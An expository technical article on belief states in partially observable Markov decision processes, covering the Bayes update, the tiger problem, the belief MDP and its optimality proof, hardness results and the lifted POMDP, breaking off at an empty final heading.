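# Belief states in partially observable decision processes, and when two beliefs cannot be told apart

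## Hidden states, histories and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it cannot see. The agent knows how likely each action is to move the world from one state to another and how likely each observation is along the way, but its observations may be noisy or may fit several states equally well. Operations researchers and control engineers developed the theory, mostly from the 1960s onward, for problems such as deciding when to stop a machine and inspect it. Roboticists and AI researchers took it up later. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, open with a robot in an office building whose corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some small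 chance that it is on the fifth.

An agent that cannot observe the state directly can hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it as it acts and observes. The theory treats each belief as a state, which turns the partially observable process into a fully observable one. This raises the question of when two different beliefs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities for future observations whatever the agent does.

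### From visible states to hidden ones

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always sees the current state. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability T(s, a, s') that taking action a in state s moves the world to state s'. Most versions add a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the goal is to find the behaviour with the largest expected total reward. Over an unlimited future, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states as well would not help predict it. The agent therefore needs no memory. Some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal from every starting state, a result that Kaelbling and colleagues credit to Ronald Howard.

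Howard pictured an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) adds fog over the pond, so the frog's position is only partly observable.

Hiding the state from an agent can reduce its reward by more than one might expect. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives a two-state example from Singh and colleagues (1994). Action 1 moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 and does nothing in state 2, while action 2 moves it from state 2 to state 1 and does nothing in state 1. The agent receives a reward of r when it changes state and −r when it does not. Both states produce the same observation. An agent that could see the state would change state at every step and collect a total discounted reward of r/(1 − γ), which is 10 for r = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that maps its current observation to a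 fixed action must repeat that action forever. At best it changes state once and then fails at every later step, for a total of −8. Choosing at random raises the expected total to 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and fail at most on the first step, so its total is at least 8.

So memory matters in a POMDP, even when the observations are worthless.

### The joint kernel

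A POMDP has the states and actions of an MDP, but the agent cannot see the states and instead receives observations from a finite set. All its probabilities can be written as a family of matrices, one for each action a and observation o. The matrix M_ao, called the joint kernel, is square, and its entry (s, s') is the probability that action a in hidden state s leads to s' and produces observation o. For a fixed action and starting state, the entries over all s' and all o sum to 1. Summing M_ao over o gives the ordinary transition matrix T_a, whose entries are T(s, a, s'). Rewards are optional, since one can study which observations an agent will receive without specifying a reward function.

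White (1991), in *A Survey of Solution Techniques for the Partially Observed Markov Decision Process*, defines the model this way and notes that it slightly generalises the usual notation, in which transitions and observations have separate probability tables. Authors who use separate tables disagree over where the observation comes from. For Kaelbling and colleagues the state that the agent lands in emits it, with probability O(s', a, o). For others the observation comes from the current state, before the move. The joint kernel covers both:

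M_ao(s, s') = T(s, a, s') O(s', a, o) when the resulting state emits the observation,

M_ao(s, s') = O(s, a, o) T(s, a, s') when the current state emits it.

It also covers cases that fit neither. Suppose a person moves between two rooms, changing rooms with probability 0.3 at each step, and a sensor on the connecting door beeps whenever they pass through. The beep depends on both the old room and the new one. The matrix for a beep has 0.3 in both off-diagonal entries, the matrix for silence has 0.7 in both diagonal entries, and all other entries are zero. No table that assigns each room its own probability of a beep can reproduce this.

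The joint kernel describes more processes than separate tables do only if the set of states is held fixed. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a model whose observations depend on the previous state adds no expressive power, because one can always convert it by enlarging the state space. For the two rooms, the enlarged state would be the pair (previous room, current room), which gives four states instead of two. Monahan treats the joint form, which automata theorists call a stochastic sequential machine, as the more general object, and the POMDP with separate tables as a special case. Enlarging the state space also enlarges the set of beliefs, some of which differ only in their information about the previous state.

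### Histories, policies and beliefs

The agent's history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received: a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, and so on up to the latest observation. In the standard model, the agent collects rewards but does not observe them, so they are not part of the history unless the modeller includes them in the observations.

A policy is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, from the history. (White uses "policy" for the rule at a single step and "strategy" for the whole sequence of rules.) Any way an agent could choose actions without direct access to the hidden state is a policy in this sense.

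Histories are awkward to work with because there are so many of them. With three actions and two observations, each step multiplies their number by six, so there are more than 60 million after ten steps. The belief summarizes a history far more compactly, as a probability distribution over the hidden states. It is written as a row vector b whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, where b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s. If the world has two states, a single number specifies the belief, however long the history.

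Kaelbling and colleagues reject keeping only the most likely state, because an agent has to take account of how uncertain it is. A robot that is 51% sure of its location and one that is 99% sure of the same location have the same best guess, but the less certain robot may benefit from looking for a landmark.

### The Bayes update

Suppose the agent's belief is b, it takes action a, and it receives observation o. What should it believe now? The probability that the world ends in state s' and also produces o is a sum over all the places where it could have started:

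Σ_s b(s) M_ao(s, s').

This is the s' entry of the row vector b M_ao. The total of that vector's entries is the probability of receiving o at all, given b and a. Bayes' rule divides the joint probability by the total, so

new belief = b M_ao / (sum of the entries of b M_ao).

The rule is defined only when the total is above zero, meaning the observation was possible. White gives it in this form, and the longer formula in Kaelbling and colleagues is equivalent but uses separate tables for transitions and observations. The policy does not appear in the rule because an agent chooses its action from its history, perhaps randomly, so given the history, that choice carries no further information about the hidden state.

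One can combine two successive updates by multiplying b by the first matrix, then by the second, and dividing once at the end, because dividing after the first update would only rescale the vector.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. The agent can move east or west. Each action works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary square, goes east and does not see the goal. It is now in square 1 only if the move failed, from square 1 or square 2, which has probability 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.067. It is in square 2 if it moved east from square 1, which has probability 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. Square 4 also gets 0.3,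 from the case where the agent started there and moved east into the wall. Dividing by the total, 0.667, which is the probability of not seeing the goal, gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. A second step east without seeing the goal gives 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent is already fairly sure that it is at the east end, although all the squares it has seen look the same.

An agent has a belief both just before and just after each observation, and papers differ over which one they mean. After taking action a but before learning o, the agent's distribution is b T_a, the old belief carried forward by the dynamics. After learning o, it is the Bayes update above. The distribution before the observation is the average of the possible beliefs after it, each weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to it. Zhang and Liu, in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning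 in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, state the usual convention, that the belief is the distribution of the current state given the past and the current observation. An agent needs this belief to choose an action, since it has already received the observation when it acts. The convention a paper uses tends to go with which state it assumes emits the observation, and two correct papers can give different numbers for the same agent at the same moment.

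### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. It receives −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and produces one of two reports, "tiger on the left" or "tiger on the right", which is correct with probability 0.85. After the agent opens either door, the problem resets. The tiger is placed behind a random door, and the report that follows is equally likely to be either one.

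The belief is a pair (left, right), the probabilities that the tiger is behind each door. The joint kernel for listening and hearing the tiger on the left has 0.85 and 0.15 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because listening does not move the tiger. For listening and hearing it on the right, the diagonal entries are 0.15 and 0.85. For opening either door and hearing the tiger on either side, all four entries are 0.25.

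The agent starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5), listens, and hears the tiger on the left. Multiplying by the kernel gives (0.425, 0.075), which sums to 0.5, and dividing by that sum gives (0.85, 0.15). The agent listens a second time and hears the tiger on the left again. The product is then (0.7225, 0.0225), the sum is 0.745, and the new belief is about (0.97, 0.03). If the agent had instead heard the tiger on the right the second time, the product would have been (0.1275, 0.1275) and the belief would have returned to (0.5, 0.5).

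Each report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each report of "right" divides them by the same amount. The combined effect of the reports therefore depends only on how many more there are of one kind than the other, not on their order.

| Surplus of "left" reports | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door now |
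|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The last column is 10 times the belief minus 100 times its complement. With a single decision left, opening the right door has a higher expected reward than listening, which has a reward of −1, once the belief passes 0.9. One report does not raise the belief that far, but two matching reports do.

Opening a door resets the belief to (0.5, 0.5), whatever it was before, because the update multiplies it by a matrix of equal entries and divides by the sum. What the agent had learned about the old tiger is useless for the new one, and the update discards it without any special rule.

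### Where the belief state came from

The subject has no clear single inventor. The paper most often cited is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), published in the *Journal of Mathematical Analysis and Applications*. IBM's Nordic Laboratory had issued a report by Åström under nearly the same title the year before. Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* also appeared in 1965. Monahan credits Striebel with proving that, for a wide class of control problems, a decision maker needs to keep only the vector of state probabilities from the past. He also names Shiryaev and Dynkin as the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete information, and Drake as the builder of the first explicit POMDP. Spaan gives a different list, starting with Stratonovich in 1960.

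Replacing the history with the belief still left a computational problem, because there are infinitely many beliefs. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed that when finitely many decisions remain, the best achievable payoff is a convex function of the belief made up of finitely many linear pieces. They used this result to develop an algorithm, which they tried on a machine-maintenance example.

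In AI the standard reference is the 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, who say that part of their purpose is to summarize the operations-research work. Their earlier paper, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994), had already presented the belief state, its update and the tiger problem with its listening accuracy of 0.85. Monahan uses the term "information vector" and White "information process", but AI researchers settled on "belief state".

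### Detail that no observation reflects

It is a theorem that the belief loses nothing the agent could use, and the proof comes with the construction of the belief MDP. But the belief can also keep distinctions that no observation could test, as Spaan's two-state example shows. In that example, action 1 moves the world from state 1 to state 2, or leaves it in state 2 if it is already there, so the new belief is (0, 1) whatever the old one was. The agent becomes certain of the state even though its observation carries no information. Both states give the same observation after every action, so an agent certain of state 1 and an agent certain of state 2 expect identical observations from any course of action, and nothing they observe could show which of them is right.

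In the tiger problem, by contrast, different beliefs can be told apart. An agent at (0.5, 0.5) assigns probability 0.5 to the next report being "left", while an agent at (0.85, 0.15) assigns it 0.745, so repeated trials from each starting point would reveal the difference. In larger POMDPs, a belief can include some details that will affect later observations and others that never will, and the list of probabilities does not show which are which.

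## The belief MDP: replacing hidden states with beliefs

An agent that updates its belief by Bayes' rule always knows its current belief, even when it has little idea which state the world is in. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new, fully observable decision process, the belief MDP. The belief MDP has the same optimal value as the original POMDP, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the POMDP.

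### States, actions, transitions and rewards

The states of the belief MDP are all the probability distributions over the hidden states. With two hidden states, these distributions form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. The belief MDP has the same actions as the POMDP.

For the transitions, suppose the agent holds belief b and takes action a. Each observation o arrives with probability P(o | b, a), which is the sum of the entries of b M_ao, and sends the agent to one definite new belief. If several observations lead to the same new belief b', their chances add up:

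P(b' | b, a) = Σ P(o | b, a), summed over the observations o whose update gives b'.

The belief update is deterministic, so all the randomness in the next belief comes from the observation, as Wei (2024) notes in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. An agent that predicted without conditioning on its observations would follow a single path of beliefs for each sequence of actions.

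The reward for taking action a in belief b is the expected reward, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a).

In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard one report of "left" has the belief (0.85, 0.15). If it listens again, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to about 0.97 with probability 0.745 and falls back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Its expected reward is −1 for listening, −6.5 for opening the right door and −83.5 for opening the left one. After it opens a door, either report can follow with probability 0.5. Both lead to the belief (0.5, 0.5), so their probabilities have to be summed, giving the belief MDP a single transition with probability 1.

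That merging loses track of which observation the agent received. The observation-labelled belief MDP keeps this information by labelling each transition with the observation that caused it. The plain version is enough for questions about reward, but questions about what an agent will observe require the labels.

The agent does not choose its belief, because Bayes' rule fixes it. It therefore cannot earn reward merely by believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the reward function makes this seem possible. If the model is correct, the tiger really is on the left on 97% of the occasions when the agent believes "left" with probability 0.97. Opening the right door on those occasions brings a reward of 10 or −100, and 6.7 on average.

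### Why the belief is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The proof that the belief is a sufficient statistic takes three steps.

Start from an initial belief b₀ and take any history h = a₀, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t. Let c(h) be the product of the probabilities with which the agent's policy chose the actions in h. The probability that h occurs and that the world is then in state s is

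P(h, s) = c(h) w_h(s), where w_h = b₀ M_{a₀o₁} ⋯ M_{a_{t−1}o_t}.

This follows by induction. Before any action or observation, the formula gives b₀(s). Each further action a multiplies the probability by the policy's chance of choosing a after h, which is the same for every hidden state because the policy depends only on h. The action and observation then multiply the vector by M_ao, whose entries depend on the past only through the current hidden state because the process is Markov.

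We then divide by the sum over all states to get the probability of s given h. The factor c(h) cancels, leaving w_h divided by the sum of its entries, which is the belief b_h that the update rule produces. So the belief is the correct conditional distribution of the hidden state, whatever policy the agent followed.

Finally, consider what comes after h. If the agent now takes actions a, a', a'' and so on, the probability that it observes o, o', o'' and so on is

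b_h M_ao M_a'o' M_a''o'' ⋯ 1,

where 1 is a column of ones. The history appears only through b_h. The same holds for the expected reward at each later step, so two histories with the same belief agree about everything that can follow under the same plan. A tiger-problem agent that has heard "left", "right", "left" has no advantage over one that has heard "left" once.

The history in this proof has to include everything the agent learns. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026), for example, the agent also sees the cost of each step, so its summary of the past must take the costs into account. Suppose the tiger stayed where it was after a door opened. An agent that saw its reward would know for certain where the tiger was, but if it updated only on the uninformative report, it would still be unsure.

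### The same optimal value

Let V_n(h) be the largest expected reward that any policy can collect in the next n steps after history h. With no steps left it is 0. With n steps left, the agent picks an action, collects the expected reward, and continues from a history that is one action and one observation longer:

V_n(h) = max over a of [ Σ_s b_h(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b_h, a) V_{n−1}(hao) ].

If V_{n−1} depends on the history only through the belief, then so does every term on the right-hand side, and hence so does V_n. By induction this holds for every n, an argument that White sketches for the joint-kernel model. The equation is then exactly the one for the optimal n-step value of the belief MDP. Choosing actions at random cannot increase this value, because the expected reward of a mixture of actions is an average and cannot exceed that of the best action.

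When the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step, the rewards after step n add at most γⁿ R_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so two problems with equal n-step values for every n also have equal infinite-horizon values. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that, for finite sets of states, actions and observations and bounded rewards, the optimal value of the belief MDP at b equals the optimal value of the POMDP after every history whose belief is b.

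For the agent at 0.85 with two steps left and no discounting, the equation gives listening a higher value than opening a door. Listening gives an immediate reward of −1. With probability 0.745, the agent then reaches 0.97 and opens the right-hand door for an expected 6.7. With probability 0.255, it returns to 0.5, where its best action is to listen again, at −1. The total is −1 + 4.975 − 0.255 = 3.72. If it opens the right-hand door immediately, it gets an expected −6.5, and its best next action is to listen at −1, for a total of −7.5.

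The equality is also a special case of a more general result about MDPs. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that replacing an MDP's states with coarser ones leaves every optimal value unchanged if the replacement preserves, for every action, the expected reward and the probability of landing in each coarser state. Here the original states are histories and the coarser states are beliefs, and both conditions hold because the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

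### Turning one policy into the other

A policy for the belief MDP is a rule μ from beliefs to actions. To use it in the POMDP, the agent updates its belief b after each observation and takes the action μ(b). Kaelbling and colleagues found that for the discounted tiger problem with no final step, an agent that starts at (0.5, 0.5) should listen at beliefs 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 and open a door at 0.03 and 0.97. Written as a rule on histories, this policy has the agent keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door.

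Copying a POMDP policy in the belief MDP takes more care, because the policy may depend on the observations themselves, and an agent in the belief MDP sees only beliefs. Suppose a policy's next action after opening a door depends on which report followed. In the belief MDP both reports lead to (0.5, 0.5), so the agent cannot know which one it was. After action a moves it from b to b', the agent can instead draw an observation at random from those that lead from b to b', each in proportion to its probability. In this case it tosses a fair coin. The sampled histories occur with the same probabilities as real ones, so the copied policy earns the same expected reward as the original. Any expected reward that a policy can achieve in one problem is therefore achievable in the other.

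### A five-state example

*From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026) gives a small example where the equality can be checked by hand. It has five states, s₀, s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂, and two actions, a and b. States s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, and each of the other states has its own. From s₀, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each. The agent then chooses again without knowing which of the two it is in. Action b gives a reward of 2 in one of them and 0 in the other, where action a would give 1.

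The best the agent can do is take a and then b, for an expected total of 1/2 × (1 + 2) + 1/2 × (1 + 0) = 2.

The belief MDP starts at the belief that assigns probability 1 to s₀. Action a now leads with probability 1 to a single belief, which assigns probability 1/2 to each of s₁ and s₂, because the agent receives the same observation in both states. At that belief the reward for b is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1, so the total is again 2.

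An agent that could see the states would take b in the first of the two and a in the second, for a total of 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/2. Hiding the state lowers the optimal value by 1/2, so using the value of the visible version as an estimate for the POMDP would give an overestimate. Kori and Watanabe prove that hiding states never raises the optimal value, so the visible version never gives an underestimate.

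### The general theorem

Kori and Watanabe's main result applies to systems whose moves branch, whether the branching is random, merely possible, or weighted by non-negative numbers. An observation is a function of the state, and they handle noisy observations by enlarging the state space. The belief construction first moves a belief forward by the dynamics, then splits the result into parts, one for each observation. They prove that the best value over all schedulers, their word for policies, is the same for the original system and the belief system.

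The theorem needs conditions on the splitting and on the scoring. Splitting a belief by observation and then recombining the parts must give back the original belief. The value of a system must come from two separate operations, one that scores a step and one that combines the branches, and their order must not matter. For a POMDP, these are adding the reward and averaging, and adding a reward to every branch before averaging gives the same number as adding it afterward. Combining branches that all have the lowest possible score must give that same score, as averaging zeros gives zero. Finally, when all the states in a belief share an observation, attaching it to each state separately must be equivalent to attaching it to the belief as a whole.

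The theorem equates the POMDP with an observation-labelled system, so dropping the labels needs a separate justification. Kori and Watanabe show that the labels can be dropped safely if, under each fixed scheduler, the sequence of observations determines the sequence of beliefs. POMDPs meet this condition because a belief, an action and an observation together allow at most one next belief.

Their version for POMDPs assumes non-negative rewards and, unlike the discounted case above, adds them up without discounting, so the total may be infinite. It also allows only deterministic policies, and the paper leaves randomised ones to future work. This restriction does not change the optimal value, because a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones and earns an average of what they earn. It would matter for agents with restricted memory, such as the memoryless agent in Spaan's two-state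 example, which does better by choosing at random than with any fixed action.

### A wrong model, a wrong prior, a poor memory

The equality of values is a theorem about the model, so it holds even when the model is wrong. In that case, the belief MDP solves the wrong problem and gives no sign of the error. Suppose the agent assumes that its hearing is 85% accurate, but it is really 65% accurate. After two reports of "left", the agent assigns probability 0.97 to "left" and expects a reward of 6.7 from opening the right-hand door. The true probability is 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), about 0.78, and the true expected reward is −14.7. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for 65% accuracy, under which the agent waits until one side leads by five reports.

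The prior can also be wrong. Suppose the tiger starts on the left 80% of the time, but the agent's initial belief is (0.5, 0.5). After hearing "right" twice, the agent believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the right, and it opens the left door. The correct probability is only 0.89, so the expected reward is −2.2. Further listening would weaken the effect of the wrong prior, and opening a door removes it, since the problem then resets to even odds. Listening cannot correct a prior of zero, however. An agent that starts out certain that the tiger is on the left remains certain however many times it hears "right", because each update multiplies the probability of "right" by some factor, and that probability is zero.

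Changing the prior does not require solving the belief MDP again, because an optimal policy on the whole belief space is optimal for every initial belief. White aims for a strategy with this property. If someone corrects the agent's prior, the agent starts its updates from a different belief and follows the same policy.

In the proof, c(h) cancels because the agent remembers its own actions. In Spaan's example, remembering the last action is enough to know the state. An agent there that picks actions by tossing a coin and then forgets the result has the belief (0.5, 0.5), and it must know its own policy to compute even that. A deterministic agent can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, which is why Kori and Watanabe's schedulers can take observations alone as input.

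Storing the belief instead of the history shortens the record, but Zhang and Liu point out that storing the probabilities exactly could require unlimited precision, so every computer that runs the update is already approximating. Some problems need much less memory. The agent in the tiger problem needs only a running count between −2 and 2, or between −5 and 5 when its hearing is 65% accurate. But Kaelbling and colleagues note that no one knew a bound, in terms of the size of the POMDP, on how much memory of this kind an optimal policy needs.

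### Unknown rules as hidden states

An agent that does not know the rules of its environment can treat them as part of the hidden state. Suppose the agent's hearing in the tiger problem is either 85% or 65% accurate, with equal probability. The hidden state then consists of the tiger's position and the hearing accuracy, so there are four states instead of two. The tiger's position can change when a door opens, but the accuracy stays fixed. This is an ordinary POMDP, so everything above applies to it.

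Each report now updates the agent's belief about both the door and the accuracy of its hearing. After two reports of "left", the agent assigns probability 0.89 to the left door and 0.58 to the higher accuracy, up from 0.5, because more accurate hearing is more likely to produce matching reports. If the reports had been "left" and "right", the probability of the higher accuracy would have fallen to 0.36. With one decision left and a probability of 0.89 on the left door, the agent should listen, whereas an agent that knew its hearing was 85% accurate would open the right-hand door after the same reports.

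This is the idea behind the Bayes-adaptive MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats it as the same kind of reduction, in which a problem that is not Markov in its natural variables becomes Markov in a summary of the history. The agent no longer needs to know the true rules, but it does need a prior over possible rules that gives some weight to the true ones. When no such prior is available, the paper's other option is the robust MDP, in which the agent knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities and maximises its worst-case reward.

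If accuracy could be any number between 0.5 and 1, there would be infinitely many hidden states, even though the tiger could still be in only two places.

### Infinitely many hidden states

When the hidden state is continuous, such as a position or a temperature, a belief is a probability measure. The simple form of Bayes' rule no longer works, because it divides by the probability of the sensor reading, and a precise reading usually has probability zero. The theory instead needs an update map that assigns a new belief to each belief, action and reading. This map must be measurable, meaning regular enough for the probabilities of later events to exist.

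*Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) constructs the belief MDP for hidden states in a Borel space, a class that includes the real line and nearly every space that appears in applications. Two beliefs count as close if bounded continuous functions of the state have nearly the same averages under both. Under this definition, the set of beliefs is itself a Borel space, so the standard theory of MDPs applies to it. For a fixed number of steps, an agent can do as well using only its current belief as it could using its full history. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) uses the same construction and extends this result to a large class of discounted problems with no final step. It also shows that a bounded, continuous cost on states and actions gives a bounded,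 continuous expected cost on beliefs.

Continuity matters because, with infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist: an agent might get ever closer to the best value without any action reaching it. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2014) shows how much continuity one can expect, using an example in which an action of size x moves the hidden position by exactly x and the agent sees the position plus some noise. If the agent knows it is at 0 and moves by 1/k, it becomes certain that it is at 1/k. As k grows, this belief approaches certainty of being at 0, but the probability of reaching exactly that certainty is 0 for every k and 1 only if the agent does not move. So the transition probabilities of the belief MDP are continuous in the weak sense, in which averages of continuous functions converge,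 but not in the stronger sense that requires the probability of every event to converge. Weak continuity is enough for a fixed optimal rule from beliefs to actions to exist, provided that the set of actions is compact and the costs are non-negative, are continuous and do not grow too fast.

The belief update is simpler when a sensor reports only which region the state is in. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa, 2026) studies this case for finitely many regions. The agent restricts its predicted distribution to the reported region and divides by that region's probability. If its prediction is uniform between 20 and 40 degrees and an alarm signals "above 30", its new belief is uniform between 30 and 40. The division fails only when the region has probability zero, a case the method handles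 explicitly. The state of the new decision process is the pair of the region and the distribution within it, and the paper gives conditions under which a fixed rule for choosing actions from these pairs is optimal. In general no finite list of numbers describes that distribution, so the paper also constructs finite approximations and bounds the resulting error in the value.

### Infinitely many beliefs

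Even a POMDP with two hidden states has a continuum of beliefs. From a given starting belief, the agent can reach only countably many of them, because there are finitely many histories of each length, but usually still infinitely many. In the tiger problem, for example, each additional report of "left" gives a belief that no shorter run of "left" reports could reach. Spaan's example is an exception, since the agent can reach only two beliefs after its first action. In general, though, one cannot fill in a table with one row per belief, as one can with one row per state for a small MDP.

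A finite system can have infinitely many beliefs because each belief assigns probabilities to states. If an agent tracks only which states are possible, its belief is a set of states, and a finite system has only finitely many such sets. Kori and Watanabe use this to show that an algorithm can decide whether some scheduler forces such a system to terminate.

There are finitely many deterministic policies for a fixed number of steps, but their number grows extremely fast as steps are added. *POMDP solution methods* (Braziunas, 2003) counts them by drawing each policy as a tree that branches on observations. In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, a four-step policy has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 points where it chooses an action, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, policies. For ten steps there are 3¹⁰²³. Exact algorithms avoid listing them all by using the piecewise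 linear shape of the optimal value, but hardness results limit what any algorithm can do.

| Problem | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find an optimal policy | Finite POMDP, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether some policy exceeds a given value | Finite POMDP, no final step | Undecidable |
| Find the best controller with a given number of memory states | Fully specified finite POMDP | NP-hard |
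| Compute the optimal value for one more step | Time measured against the sizes of the POMDP and of the old and new value functions | A polynomial-time algorithm would prove NP = RP |

Braziunas credits the first result to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987). A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size, and it is as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way. Most researchers expect such problems to have no fast general algorithm. The second result, due to Madani and colleagues (1999), is that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP. A finite discounted POMDP always has an optimal policy, so the difficulty lies in comparing the optimal value exactly with a threshold.

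Discounting still makes approximation possible. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, everything that happens after step 238 changes the total by less than 0.01, so an agent that plans 238 steps ahead gets within 0.01 of the optimal value. Approximation cannot settle the threshold question when the optimal value is exactly at the threshold, because planning any finite number of steps ahead leaves open whether the value is slightly above or below it.

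The third result, which Braziunas attributes to Littman and to Meuleau and colleagues, means that restricting the agent to a small memory does not make planning easy. The fourth, from Kaelbling and colleagues, concerns a single round of value iteration, which builds the optimal value one step at a time. RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly, with errors in one direction only, and few researchers expect it to equal NP.

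## How beliefs move and what they predict: the transition and observation maps

Each step of the belief MDP involves calculating how likely each observation is and which belief comes next. Separating these calculations is useful because an agent can move its belief forward either by using the new observation or by working out only how the hidden state is likely to have moved. The two methods give different processes on the same set of beliefs, and these processes can lead to different predictions of what the agent will observe.

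### The observation map

Write P(o | s, a) for the sum of row s of M_ao, which is the probability that observation o follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The observation map extends this from states to beliefs by averaging:

P(o | b, a) = Σ_s b(s) P(o | s, a).

The probability of an observation, given the current belief and action, is also the number Bayes' rule divides by when updating the belief. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens at belief (0.85, 0.15) hears "left" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

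Because the map is an average, mixing two beliefs mixes their predictions in the same proportions, and different beliefs can give the same prediction. With two possible observations, the prediction for one action is a single number, while a belief over three states takes two numbers to specify. So a belief usually shares its next-step prediction with many others, and any difference between them can appear only in later predictions, if at all.

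### Moving a belief with and without the observation

The Bayes update, b M_ao / P(o | b, a), uses the new observation. A second transition map, the lifted map, ignores it and pushes the belief through the dynamics alone:

new belief = b T_a.

The lifted map gives the belief that an outsider should hold if they know the agent's actions but hear none of its observations. In the tiger problem, the lifted map for listening leaves every belief unchanged. An outsider who starts at (0.5, 0.5) and watches the agent listen ten times is still at (0.5, 0.5), while the agent moves to (0.85, 0.15) or (0.15, 0.85) after its first observation.

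The lifted map and the observation map are linear, but the Bayes update is not. For example, an equal mixture of the beliefs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.85, 0.15) is (0.675, 0.325). After a report of "left", the first entries of the two original beliefs become 0.85 and 0.970, which average 0.910, but the first entry of the mixture becomes 0.922. The average matches the mixture if the two updated beliefs are weighted in the ratio 0.5 to 0.745, the probabilities of "left" under each original belief, because the report is evidence for the belief under which it was more likely.

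*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), a paper on simplifying the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents, draws a related distinction between physical and "epistemic" processes. A physical process evolves in the same way whatever the agent observes, whereas in an epistemic process, such as the belief MDP, the observation helps determine the next state. A report of "left" or "right" changes the agent's belief about where the tiger is but doesn't move the tiger.

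### The lifted POMDP

The lifted map and the observation map together define a process called the lifted POMDP. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai (2025) introduced it under this name in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* to compare an agent's model of the world with the world itself. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain minimises errors in predicting its own sensory input, and the paper examines in what sense the brain's model has to match the environment. In plain notation, the lifted POMDP is defined as follows.

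- The states are the probability distributions w over the hidden states.
- The actions and observations are those of the original POMDP.
- Action a moves w to w T_a with certainty.
- At w, observation o has probability Σ_s w(s) P(o | s).

Baltieri and colleagues point out that this POMDP is unusual because its transitions are deterministic and only its observations are random. They also assume that the current state emits the observation independently of the next state. The sensor that beeps when a person changes rooms violates that assumption, as does the tiger's report, which depends on the action. To model such cases, one can enlarge the state space or let the observation probability depend on the action, as in P(o | b, a) above.

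Baltieri and colleagues speculate that lifted distributions may be related to predictive beliefs, which an agent holds just before an observation, and that the states of the belief MDP would be their counterparts just after it. The match is exact for only one step, because a predictive belief is conditioned on every observation so far and a lifted distribution on none. If the agent has heard "left" once and is about to hear a second report, its predictive belief is 0.85, but the lifted distribution is still 0.5.

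### Where the lifting comes from

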